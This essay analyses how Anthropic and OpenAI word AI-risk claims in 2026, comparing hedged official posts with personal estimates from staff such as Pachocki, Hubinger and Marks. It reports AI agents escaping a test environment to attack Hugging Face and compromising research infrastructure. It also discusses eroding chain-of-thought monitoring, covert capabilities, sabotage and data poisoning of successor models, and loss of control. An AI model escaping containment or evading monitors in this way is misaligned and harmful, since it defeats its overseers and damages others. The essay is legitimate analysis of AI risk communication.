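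OpenAI did better with another target. In autumn 2025 it announced that it wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that September it reported that it had succeeded. It defined an intern as AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements to judge its success, but outsiders at least had a definition they could dispute.

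Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote Anthropic's post with Marina Favaro, who leads The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society. A month earlier, in *Import AI 455*, an issue of his personal newsletter, Clark (2026) had estimated a 60% or greater chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The company did not publish that estimate. Clark also gave a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

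Favaro, or some of the 17 people who gave feedback on the post, may have disagreed with Clark's estimate. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid a forecast that could embarrass it. But it had been willing to make a company forecast in 2025, when it told the White House how soon it expected powerful AI.

Anthropic also hedged its position on a pause. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It wrote that if other leading developers verifiably stopped, "we expect that we would" do so as well, which is a prediction that falls short of a promise. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted the sentence about the option. But *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause, and the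 headline on Isidore's (2026) *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* presented the option as a call for a "global freeze". Anthropic could correct either report by pointing to its exact words, but many readers would have seen only the headline.

### Precise about capability, vague about danger

In most of these documents, the most specific claims are about what AI can do.

| Source | Capability | Danger |
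|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | More than a 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade | The results of deploying untrustworthy AI "could be catastrophic" |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | AI could conceivably exceed experts in most domains within ten years | Existential risk is a possibility |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Very small discoveries by AI in 2026, and more significant ones from 2028 | The risks are "potentially catastrophic" |
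| Anthropic, June 2026 | The typical engineer merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024 | Self-improvement "might" raise the risk of losing control |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028 | Automating everything "would be dangerous" |

Better evidence explains part of the difference. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Its best model achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Nobody has a comparable series of measurements for loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that annotated OpenAI's blueprint, pointed out that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. OpenAI had written that policymakers "lack reliable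 ways to measure progress" towards self-improvement, and it wanted the government to develop some.

Commercial incentives could produce the same pattern. Figures on capability impress customers and recruits, but putting a number on the danger could alarm them and give regulators a reason to act. Critics called the June posts marketing for the companies' share sales. But the business professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's post, as quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

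Anthropic included details that made its models look less impressive. It warned that the eightfold rise in code was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It also tested whether Claude could suggest better next steps than its researchers had taken. Its best model won 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a detour, but Anthropic reported in a footnote that the models won only about 20% of the time when the researcher had already chosen well. A company interested only in advertising would have left out that footnote, and would have had good reason to print Clark's 60% figure.

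A lack of evidence is a weaker explanation for other omissions. Anthropic mentioned "rare occurrences of misalignment present in today's models" and warned that these could compound as models build their successors. Researchers can count these occurrences in tests, but the post gives no rate or trend. In a research agenda published in May, which Axios saw first, Anthropic had already promised "detailed information" about how AI had sped up its work, but only "ideas about the implications" of self-improvement. It provided the detailed information within a month.

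The lack of measurements is a good reason for figures about danger to be rougher than figures about code, but it does not explain why the companies left out figures they could have collected. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's blueprint was "not exactly leveling with you about the full scope of the problem", though he thought it much better than he had expected.

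### Can a company be uncertain and still checkable?

The best defence of hedges is that they are accurate. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash because millions of drivers have crashed. No AI has taken control from humanity, so a company that announced a 7% chance of it would be claiming knowledge it doesn't have. People also drop the definitions behind numbers when they repeat them, as happened with Amodei's 25%. In 2023 Anthropic admitted more doubt than most companies would, writing that its whole picture of rapid progress "may be completely wrongheaded" and that its work might have biased it.

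But a sentence can be accurate and still give readers almost no information. "This bridge could collapse" is true of every bridge. An engineer who has inspected a bridge can usually say more, even without having seen it fall.

Anthropic itself has published a probability without frequency data. A footnote to *Core views* put the chance of human-level AI at more than 10%, although nobody had built such a system before. Anthropic explained that it expected developers to use about 1,000 times as much computation within five years, and that the step from there to human-level ability relied on "informed intuition". It added that its staff disagreed mostly about that step. An estimate of danger in the same form would have rested on weaker evidence, but "greater than 1%" or "greater than 10%" would still have been more informative than "could be catastrophic".

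A company could show how unsure it is by giving a range. By saying "between 1% and 30%", it would tell readers that the risk is neither negligible nor nearly certain, and that they shouldn't rely on the midpoint. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about how much more they produced with its latest model. It published the median answer, about four times as much, and cautioned that the true figure was probably lower. It could ask the same people how likely they think a loss of control is and publish the spread of answers, which would be opinions, as the productivity estimates were.

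Conditional forecasts can separate the parts of a risk that readers can check from the parts they can't. Suppose Tarn puts the chance that a model trains its own successor by 2029 at 50%. If one does, Tarn gives a 20% chance that the successor escapes its developer's monitoring, and if it escapes, a 10% chance that it kills millions of people. The risk by this route is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. Readers can watch for the first two events and, since they can't wait for the third, dispute the 10% estimate directly.

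A probability range can be too wide to be useful, and a newspaper would probably put its upper end in the headline, but careful wording did not prevent misleading headlines in June 2026 either. A company that still won't give odds could at least specify what evidence would change its behaviour. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that in a pessimistic scenario its job would be to "sound the alarm", but that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot". Three years later it wrote that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it did not propose a trigger.

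## OpenAI cites its chief scientist's essay, September 2026

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on its website. The essay's warning has more detail and fewer hedges than OpenAI's company posts, but it was published under Pachocki's name alone. The same day OpenAI posted *Research acceleration* (2026), an unsigned set of measurements of how much AI was speeding up its own research. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, quoted the essay in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), a post calling for new AI laws.

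Pachocki's most serious claim applies to every developer, including OpenAI. He wrote that he currently believes "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling here means training AI systems with more and more computing power.

None of the three documents contains the word "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic". Pachocki worries about whether humans will "remain in control of the future", but he gives no odds that they will lose control.

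The posts followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also just begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

### How Pachocki argued for caution

Pachocki wrote that developers make AI by repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power, which produces a system that nobody fully understands. He called such AI "grown more than designed" and concluded that people cannot assume it holds human values.

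Developers have two main ways of instilling those values, and Pachocki described a weakness in each. They can reward a model during training for behaving well, but the good behavior may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, followed a rule against manipulating people but still did other things that were clearly unacceptable. Developers can also train a model on text chosen to encourage good values. If they then push it hard enough towards difficult goals, it can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to permit whatever achieves the goal.

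Because neither method is reliable, developers need a way to check what a model is doing. OpenAI's main check is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI rewards the model for results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki gave three reasons this check is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing out their reasoning.

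Based on internal results, Pachocki had "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI). He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn called this circular, because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is closer to the logic of an arms race, in which every step can be sound and still nobody has a reason to stop. Pachocki warned against letting defence become "an excuse for recklessness" and recommended combining safety research with a coordinated slowdown.

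### "I believe" and "OpenAI will"

In a single sentence, Pachocki promised on OpenAI's behalf that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and added, as his own opinion, "I believe broader interventions are required".

He also used the first person for his concern that nobody is prepared for rapid progress, his forecast about self-improvement and his judgement about all labs. He wrote "I expect and hope" about voluntary slowdowns, and "I believe" when he called for governments to make international coordination a top priority. When he spoke for OpenAI, he mostly described what the company would do. Besides withholding scaling, it would keep working on alignment and monitoring, and would make defence "a primary focus" of how it deploys AI.

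Some sentences mention neither "I" nor a company, such as "This is a time that calls for extreme caution." Only Pachocki signed them, but a company could easily have written them. His "we" means the company in "We at OpenAI" and everyone in "we all need to make a conscious choice". When he wrote that "we" have no satisfactory theory of generalisation (how a model applies its training to new situations), he could have meant OpenAI or the whole field.

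Pachocki's views and OpenAI's plans differ most clearly over recursive self-improvement. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards it because "we believe it is the only way to remain at the frontier". He then stressed that this did not mean he thought greatly accelerating such research, especially in the short term, was the right thing for the research community to do together. These positions are compatible, because someone can want all companies to slow down and still think their own should keep up with the others. But readers can't treat Pachocki's preferences as a description of OpenAI's policy.

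The chief scientist's opinion is unlikely to have surprised OpenAI. He had signed a July letter asking the US government to pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026).

### What OpenAI accepted under its own name

In the unsigned post, OpenAI itself admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full, aligned recursive self-improvement, and that it could not assume safety work would keep pace with capabilities. The company wrote as "we" and did not hedge with "could" or "potentially", so the statement is an official position.

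OpenAI's claim is still weaker than Pachocki's. OpenAI described a stage of AI development that it could not yet reach safely, but a developer could accept that and still move quickly through the earlier stages. Pachocki was writing about the current pace of every developer, and he thought they would soon have to slow down.

OpenAI also made a commitment similar to the one in the essay. If it found that going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", it would "respond appropriately including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it could not safeguard. OpenAI did not define an unacceptable risk and would itself decide when it had found one. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz proposed making OpenAI's commitments to slow or stop legally binding under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

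The post does show what the commitment had meant in practice. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the newest models it planned to release.

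On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure computers because of early evidence of the model's hacking ability. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

Suppose Astra-class models had been using 100 units of computing power. They lost about 59, and the other models gained about 50. If those 50 units were a 17.2% rise, the other models had been using about 290. The total fell from about 390 units to 381, roughly 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls arrive. The Next Web was harsher, saying this was what a safety restriction achieved "inside one company that wanted it to work". The same could happen under Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling, since OpenAI could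 hold back one model and train others at full speed.

OpenAI made another promise, which outsiders can check more easily, to keep publishing data on its progress towards self-improvement even if no law required it to. On 18 November it released a second set of measurements, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

### What Lehane kept and left out

Lehane used "we" and announced policy on OpenAI's behalf, so the claims he made in his own words are the company's. The table shows how Lehane handled eight of Pachocki's claims in his post.

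| Claim in the essay | Pachocki's wording | Lehane's post | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moment calls for extreme caution | No "I" or "OpenAI" | Quotes "extreme caution" and credits Pachocki | Repeated as Pachocki's |
| Nobody is prepared for rapid progress | "I am concerned" | Warns that AI could outpace the institutions governing it | Softened |
| OpenAI will withhold scaling as needed | "OpenAI will" | OpenAI will slow or stop if the safety risk is unacceptable | Repeated, without "unilaterally" |
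| Broader interventions are required | "I believe" | Backs national rules and four California bills | Turned into policy |
| Voluntary slowdowns should become common | "I expect and hope" | Wants shared standards for when to slow or stop | Softened |
| International coordination should be a top priority | "I believe" | Calls compatible international standards necessary | Softened |
| Monitoring of chains of thought is becoming less reliable | "our evaluations indicate" | Lists this monitoring among OpenAI's safeguards | Warning omitted |
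| No lab is safe enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer | "I believe" | Nothing | Omitted |

Lehane closely followed a sentence in which Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would continue to pursue technical solutions to alignment and monitoring, build defensive systems and hold back when necessary. Pachocki went on to say that he believed broader interventions were required. Lehane dropped the "I believe" and wrote that technical work inside individual labs "will not be enough", which turned a personal opinion into a company position.

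But Lehane left out Pachocki's fear, expressed in the next part of the essay, that nobody was prepared. According to Lehane, Pachocki had written that "the rapid rise of machine intelligence" called for extreme caution. In the essay, a nearly identical phrase appears in the sentence where Pachocki expressed that fear.

Lehane also wrote that Astra's capabilities, the evidence on research and the essay "all point in the same direction". He went on to describe that direction as AI advancing quickly and policy needing to keep up. Someone who wanted new laws could accept that and still think every developer should continue at full speed. Without Lehane's explanation, the quoted phrase sounds like agreement with the whole essay.

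Lehane's post is more reassuring about monitoring than Pachocki's essay. Lehane told readers that OpenAI monitors everything Astra does, including its chain of thought, but did not mention Pachocki's warning that such monitoring is losing its value. He added that safeguards "must continue to stay ahead of capabilities", which implies that they are ahead now. Pachocki could agree with that and still expect the lead to disappear. Legislators who read only Lehane's post would not learn that OpenAI's chief scientist had this concern.

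Lehane wrote that if meeting certain safety standards requires slower growth in capabilities, the standards should come first. Combined with Pachocki's view that no lab can responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, this rule implies that developers should slow down soon. OpenAI endorsed the rule but did not itself say, as Pachocki did, that the time to apply it was close.

The two posts also differ on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Pachocki explained that OpenAI was steering its research towards RSI. Three days later, Lehane wrote of fully autonomous RSI that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". Both statements can be true if OpenAI automates most of the research and keeps people in charge. The emphasis still changed with the audience, as Farrell and Gibbons' model would predict, although anyone could read both posts on the same website.

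The policies in Lehane's post were a real change for OpenAI. The company backed California bills on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for children and screening orders for synthetic genes. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them and had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. But as he described them, none of the four would limit how quickly a developer trains its models.

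### The model OpenAI had begun training

On 8 September, two days after the essay appeared, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). The training had been under way for nine days when Pachocki called for extreme caution, but none of the three documents mentions the training.

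The new model does not show that Pachocki was insincere or that OpenAI broke its word. He wrote that developers could not responsibly continue at maximum speed "for much longer", which allows them to continue for a while. OpenAI may also have been training the model under its new restrictions and more slowly than it could have.

Pachocki's judgement rules out little because he gave no date. If "much longer" means three months, OpenAI should have been planning to slow down before the end of 2026, but if it means three years, the company could train several more generations of models first. He also did not specify a test that would show when a developer had reached the limit, so readers could not tell from the essay whether the new model was consistent with his warning.

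### How news outlets attributed the claims

Most outlets credited the call for a slowdown to Pachocki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) attributed it to "the executive", and Nolan also named Pachocki as the source of the call.

Some reports named the right speaker but made his claims stronger. The headline of Cawley (2026), *No one is prepared for the consequences*, drops "I am concerned", presenting a worry as a fact. The Next Web's headline leaves out "for much longer", which turns a warning about the near future into a claim about the present. Some readers saw only the milder part of the essay, because a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, reproduces just the first four paragraphs. These include "extreme caution" and the promise to withhold scaling, but not the judgement about all labs, which comes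 in the last paragraph.

Other writers did not clearly distinguish Pachocki from OpenAI. Kahn pointed out that the research post had an "institutional byline" and credited the essay to Pachocki, but described the two posts together as a look at "how the company views the risks". Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay, & Asimov's Three Laws*, called the essay the most candid statement "from a frontier lab this year". In China, Wallstreetcn's *RSI真的来了* ("RSI is really here") credited OpenAI's chief scientist in its headline but introduced Pachocki's remark about generalisation with "OpenAI admits", which is defensible because he had written "we".

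The Next Web also attributed one of OpenAI's positions to Pachocki, reporting that he wanted regulators to make developers publish their progress towards self-improvement. That request came from OpenAI's unsigned post and does not appear in his essay, so in this case readers would have mistaken an official position for a personal one.

### Does citing the essay endorse it?

OpenAI's decision to publish the essay is good evidence that it accepted much of what Pachocki wrote. It filed the essay under safety and research, printed his job title and added no disclaimer. A chief scientist is also the obvious person to speak for a company on whether anyone has solved alignment and monitoring, since that is a technical question. Altman had long been sceptical of calls to slow down, but he shared the essay on social media and expressed support, calling it "an important essay" (Financial News, 2026).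 An OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quoted called the essay "the public statement" and said the same attitude had always been common inside the company but had "not shown enough through comms until this".

Even so, support for a long essay doesn't show which of its claims a company accepts. Pachocki presented the judgement about all labs as his own belief, but elsewhere in the essay he wrote "OpenAI will" when he meant to commit the company. Lehane wrote that OpenAI was "formally endorsing" the four California bills, but he wrote only that Pachocki "recently wrote" the essay. OpenAI had two opportunities in four days to state the judgement as its own and did not do so.

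On this evidence, OpenAI has endorsed the view that individual labs can't manage the danger alone and has committed itself to slowing down when the risk is unacceptable. It has not endorsed the judgement that no lab is safe enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. How the law treats material that a company hosts or cites is a separate question.

Lehane may have had an ordinary reason for the omission. He was inviting rival developers to write safety standards with OpenAI, and telling them that none of them was safe enough would have been a poor start. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so its lawyers may not have wanted it to say this about itself. Senior staff may also have disagreed, given Altman's earlier scepticism. Lack of space is a weak explanation, because Lehane included parental controls on chatbots.

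OpenAI leaves favorable claims to individuals as well as alarming ones. In the same week, Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company was not officially calling its new model AGI, but that its president, Greg Brockman, personally thought "we're there". That claim would have flattered OpenAI, so a wish to hide bad news can't fully explain why the company leaves bold statements to individuals.

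If a senator asked Lehane whether OpenAI believes that developers must soon slow down, he could accurately reply that this was Pachocki's opinion and that the company supports shared standards. But if the senator asked whether OpenAI would stop work on a system it could not make safe, he could not attribute to Pachocki a promise that Lehane made himself.

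## Anthropic researchers state personal extinction estimates, September 2026

Two days after OpenAI published Pachocki's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were endangering everyone's lives. That evening, 8 September, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who were staying at Anthropic, supported much of what he had written. Hubinger added a numerical estimate of extinction risk, and Marks wrote that the most senior people were generally the most worried. Anthropic responded later, in much milder terms.

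### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon had spent three years researching pretraining, first at OpenAI and then, for about four months, at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", but gave a different explanation for each. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In a passage quoted by TechSpot, he said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly". According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he wanted companies to slow down together and thought that preventing a worldwide race might require a temporary halt to work on more capable models.

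Coxon also wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduced Hubinger's full reply, which began by saying that Coxon was correct. Hubinger described a shared belief that extinction is possible, writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but he gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade as his own, introducing it with "I personally think". He then wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that solving it was not clearly on track.

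Hubinger's estimate runs to a later date than Coxon's. If the chance of extinction were the same every year and came to 10% over ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. Hubinger was worried about systems that do not exist yet, so he would presumably put even less of the risk in the early years. Someone could accept his figure and still think it very unlikely that AI will kill everyone this decade.

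Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that losing control of advanced AI would lead to extinction or something similarly severe. The numbers are close, but the survey covered more outcomes and set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more pessimistic.

### Whom "we" covers

The "we" who "earnestly believe" are most naturally read as AI researchers in general, since Hubinger was confirming a sentence about "the people building AI". Journalists interpreted "we" more narrowly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) took it to mean Hubinger and others at Anthropic, while The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* attributed the belief to "the company's staff". Newport went furthest, attributing the statement to Anthropic itself in a headline.

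Whichever group Hubinger meant, he can't have been reporting a unanimous view. When people say "we" about a profession, they are generalizing, as in "the Dutch are tall", and the generalization can be true despite many exceptions. His wording doesn't show whether almost everyone at Anthropic shares the belief or only a bare majority.

When Hubinger said "we" lack a plan, he almost certainly meant Anthropic, which he had just named. He had no evident authority to make that admission on the company's behalf, but he leads the team that would have to produce much of such a plan. Few people are better placed to know whether one exists, so readers can trust him on this even if they doubt his 10% estimate.

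It was also closer to Anthropic's official position than it sounded. As The Rundown AI pointed out, Anthropic had written in 2023 that making powerful systems reliably safe was an unsolved problem and that its research might fail. OpenAI had made a similar admission in its own name two days before Hubinger's post. Neither company's official statements had included an extinction estimate.

### Marks's disclaimer

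Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, opened his thread with a bracketed note: "Writing this in a personal capacity, not on behalf of my employer (Anthropic)." Hubinger's post has no such note, and his "I personally" applies only to his estimate.

The disclaimer stops readers from treating Marks's thread as Anthropic's position, but the thread still makes factual claims about other people's beliefs. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or "similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. These claims could be wrong, and the disclaimer does not affect whether they are.

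Marks gave no extinction estimate of his own, but his remark about seniority bears on why Anthropic has no official one. If he is right, the people who could approve an official estimate are among the most worried, so a split between frightened junior staff and relaxed senior staff can't explain the lack of one. Senior staff might still disagree with each other about the odds.

Marks said companies continue because of commercial incentives as well as the fear of less responsible rivals, whereas Coxon had explained Anthropic's conduct mainly by that fear. Marks also described something closer to a plan than Hubinger had. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make AI models good enough at alignment that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. His account and Hubinger's may differ only in whether this is called a plan or a hope.

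Nolan reported Marks's disclaimer separating his views from his employer's, as did City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Axios, which quoted him under a headline about "Anthropic insiders", and The Next Web both said where Marks works but left out the disclaimer.

### How Anthropic replied

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). A spokesperson later told reporters that the company had never hidden its view that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The table compares the researchers' claims with that statement, using the versions in City AM and The Next Web.

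| Researchers' claim | Anthropic's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill all humans | AI will bring "unprecedented risks" | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| The chance is above 10% within a decade | Nothing | Unanswered |
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | Nothing | Unanswered |
| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | It tests models for dangerous capabilities and has a policy on when to slow down | Unanswered |
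| Anthropic is not acting responsibly | It has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" | Disputed |
| Executives soften what they say in public | It has "always been transparent" about risks | Disputed by implication |
| Developers should slow down together | The industry should find a lawful, verifiable way to pace releases | Partly accepted |

An "unprecedented" risk is new, but not necessarily enormous. The first passenger jets carried unprecedented risks too. The phrase can suggest extinction to a reader who already fears it, and hacking or lawsuits to an investor.

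The line about safeguards does not really answer Coxon's criticism. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it; he had not called it fake. He could be right even if Anthropic had the best safeguards in the industry. The spokesperson also cited the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for deciding when to slow development or strengthen its safeguards, but The Next Web noted that the company had abandoned a unilateral commitment in that policy in February.

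The spokesperson's statement on slowing down was narrower than Anthropic's existing position. The spokesperson supported a way for companies to "pace how we release powerful models", while in June the company had wanted the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development, which includes training and internal use. The difference matters for Hubinger's worry because an AI system could help build its successor inside a company that never releases either. Anthropic already had a model that it was using internally and did not intend to release.

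The reply is roughly what the theory of indirect speech predicts. Reporters in effect asked Anthropic to confirm the plain meaning of what its employees had written, and the company avoided saying yes or no. Legal caution could also explain the wording, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share sale in June and US securities law restricts what a company can say publicly while preparing one. In the reported statement, Anthropic did not disown Hubinger or Marks.

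### Why "low" and "more than 10%" do not conflict

Less than a month before Hubinger's post, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as low. Its risk report, released on 14 August 2026 with information up to 15 July, assesses three dangers: AI systems acting against human intentions in high-stakes settings, AI automating research, and people using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

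Anthropic's "low" and its head of alignment science's "more than 10%" are judgements about different systems, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Anthropic's first official risk report, from February 2026, was written to evaluate how far the company's "AI systems pose catastrophic risk", given what it knew of their capabilities and its own safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a close reading of the August edition, pointed out that that edition's assessment of misalignment also covers only present models, including the unreleased one Anthropic calls Model 2.

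Hubinger was talking about superintelligence that might emerge from recursive self-improvement. He called the risk from today's models "low", the same word the report uses. He had also internally reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found the risk from models then in use to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

Both judgements can be reasonable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose today's models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 25% chance of killing everyone. An honest report on today's models would call the risk low, and an honest ten-year forecast would put the chance of extinction at about 12.5%.

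Anthropic argued for its rating partly on the grounds that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do something harmful without revealing it in their written reasoning or in actions that a monitor would notice. If that is why they are safe, that argument stops applying once models get better at hiding what they do. The report could therefore be right about today's models and still give Hubinger no reason to lower his estimate for later ones.

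The two subjects overlap because Anthropic's assessment includes ways a current model could cause trouble later, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the data used to train its successors. Hubinger would have contradicted the assessment if he had thought today's models were probably doing this, but his post gives no sign that he did. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) carried a BBC report that he did not explain how AI would wipe people out.

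"Low" is also so vague that few claims would contradict it. Mowshowitz observed that no strict boundaries separate "very low", "low" and "medium", and was inclined to choose "medium". In August, Anthropic revised an earlier rating, deciding that the risk in February had been "low".

The report describes the future in graver terms than the spokesperson did. Anthropic wrote in the section on automated research that AI models with dangerous goals might cause "unbounded harm", up to "humanity losing control over civilization entirely". It considered impacts on that scale "at least plausible" if AI becomes able to automate nearly all research in key fields. It also wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood."

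This is an official position, but it is conditional, and it concerns losing control, which is not the same as extinction. In it, Anthropic plainly admits disagreement, as the theory of group judgment would predict of a divided company. Anthropic had published it in a 186-page document a few weeks before reporters asked about Hubinger's post, so the spokesperson could have repeated it word for word.

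### Signed research and the July letter

Researchers at frontier developers were publishing under their own names before September. Carlsmith's disclaimer appeared in an essay about joining Anthropic, in which he also said he was not confident the company was the best place for him to work. Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, used the same kind of disclaimer when she wrote in September that the industry needed to slow down.

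Research published on a company's site can be harder to classify as a personal or official statement. Bowman and colleagues published a 2025 report under their own names on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, but they wrote as the company when they referred to "our Responsible Scaling Policy". They described the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on. Four months later, Anthropic issued the first official report of this kind, taking responsibility for an assessment that had begun with named researchers. Nobody has yet turned a researcher's extinction estimate into an official company position.

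In July 2026, employees of frontier developers asked the US government, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* listed the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the signatories, along with five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures at first and more than 1,300 by the time Coxon resigned.

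Like the 2023 extinction statement, the letter commits the people who signed it and not their employers. It makes a more definite request, but for the tools to slow down rather than for a slowdown. Marks, who signed it, linked to it as evidence that many staff "desperately want to slow down", but someone who only wanted governments to have the option could also have signed. The number of signatures therefore shows broad support for building the tools, but is much weaker evidence of how many signatories would use them now.

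Fortune (2026) counted at least four times since 2023 that people more senior than Coxon had made a similar argument. Anthropic had mostly escaped this kind of public criticism, which former employees had usually aimed at OpenAI. It was also unusual for serving team leaders to confirm a colleague's account on the night he left.

### Do executives say less than they fear?

Coxon accused executives and senior researchers of toning down their fears for the press "to sound sensible". He named nobody and quoted no conversation, so outsiders can't check the accusation against what any particular executive has said.

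Some evidence supports Coxon. Marks claimed that concern rises with seniority, and Axios wrote that the dozens of people its reporters had spoken to inside the companies over several months sounded "increasingly spooked". Coxon also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Giving up shares is good evidence that he meant what he said about the danger, but weaker evidence about what executives believe, because a sincere person can still misjudge how frightened a colleague is.

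Others had made the general complaint before. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the start-up Conjecture argued that people who privately want AI development to stop but publicly support something milder are lying, and that this makes it harder for those who agree with them to coordinate. Nate Soares, who runs a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, was gentler in *A case for courage* (2025). He urged people to state their beliefs plainly and argued that listeners take a warning less seriously when the speaker seems embarrassed by it.

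Coxon's charge is narrower than Leahy and Alfour's, because toning down a fear is not the same as denying it. But softening can mislead people even when nobody lies. Suppose 60 of the 100 senior staff at Tarn, the hypothetical AI developer, put the risk of extinction above 10%, but each worries about sounding hysterical and talks in public only of "serious challenges". Each of the 60 then hears mild language from the other 99 and concludes, as legislators do, that hardly anyone at Tarn is that worried. If one respected colleague gives a number, as Hubinger did, others may find that it is safe to do so.

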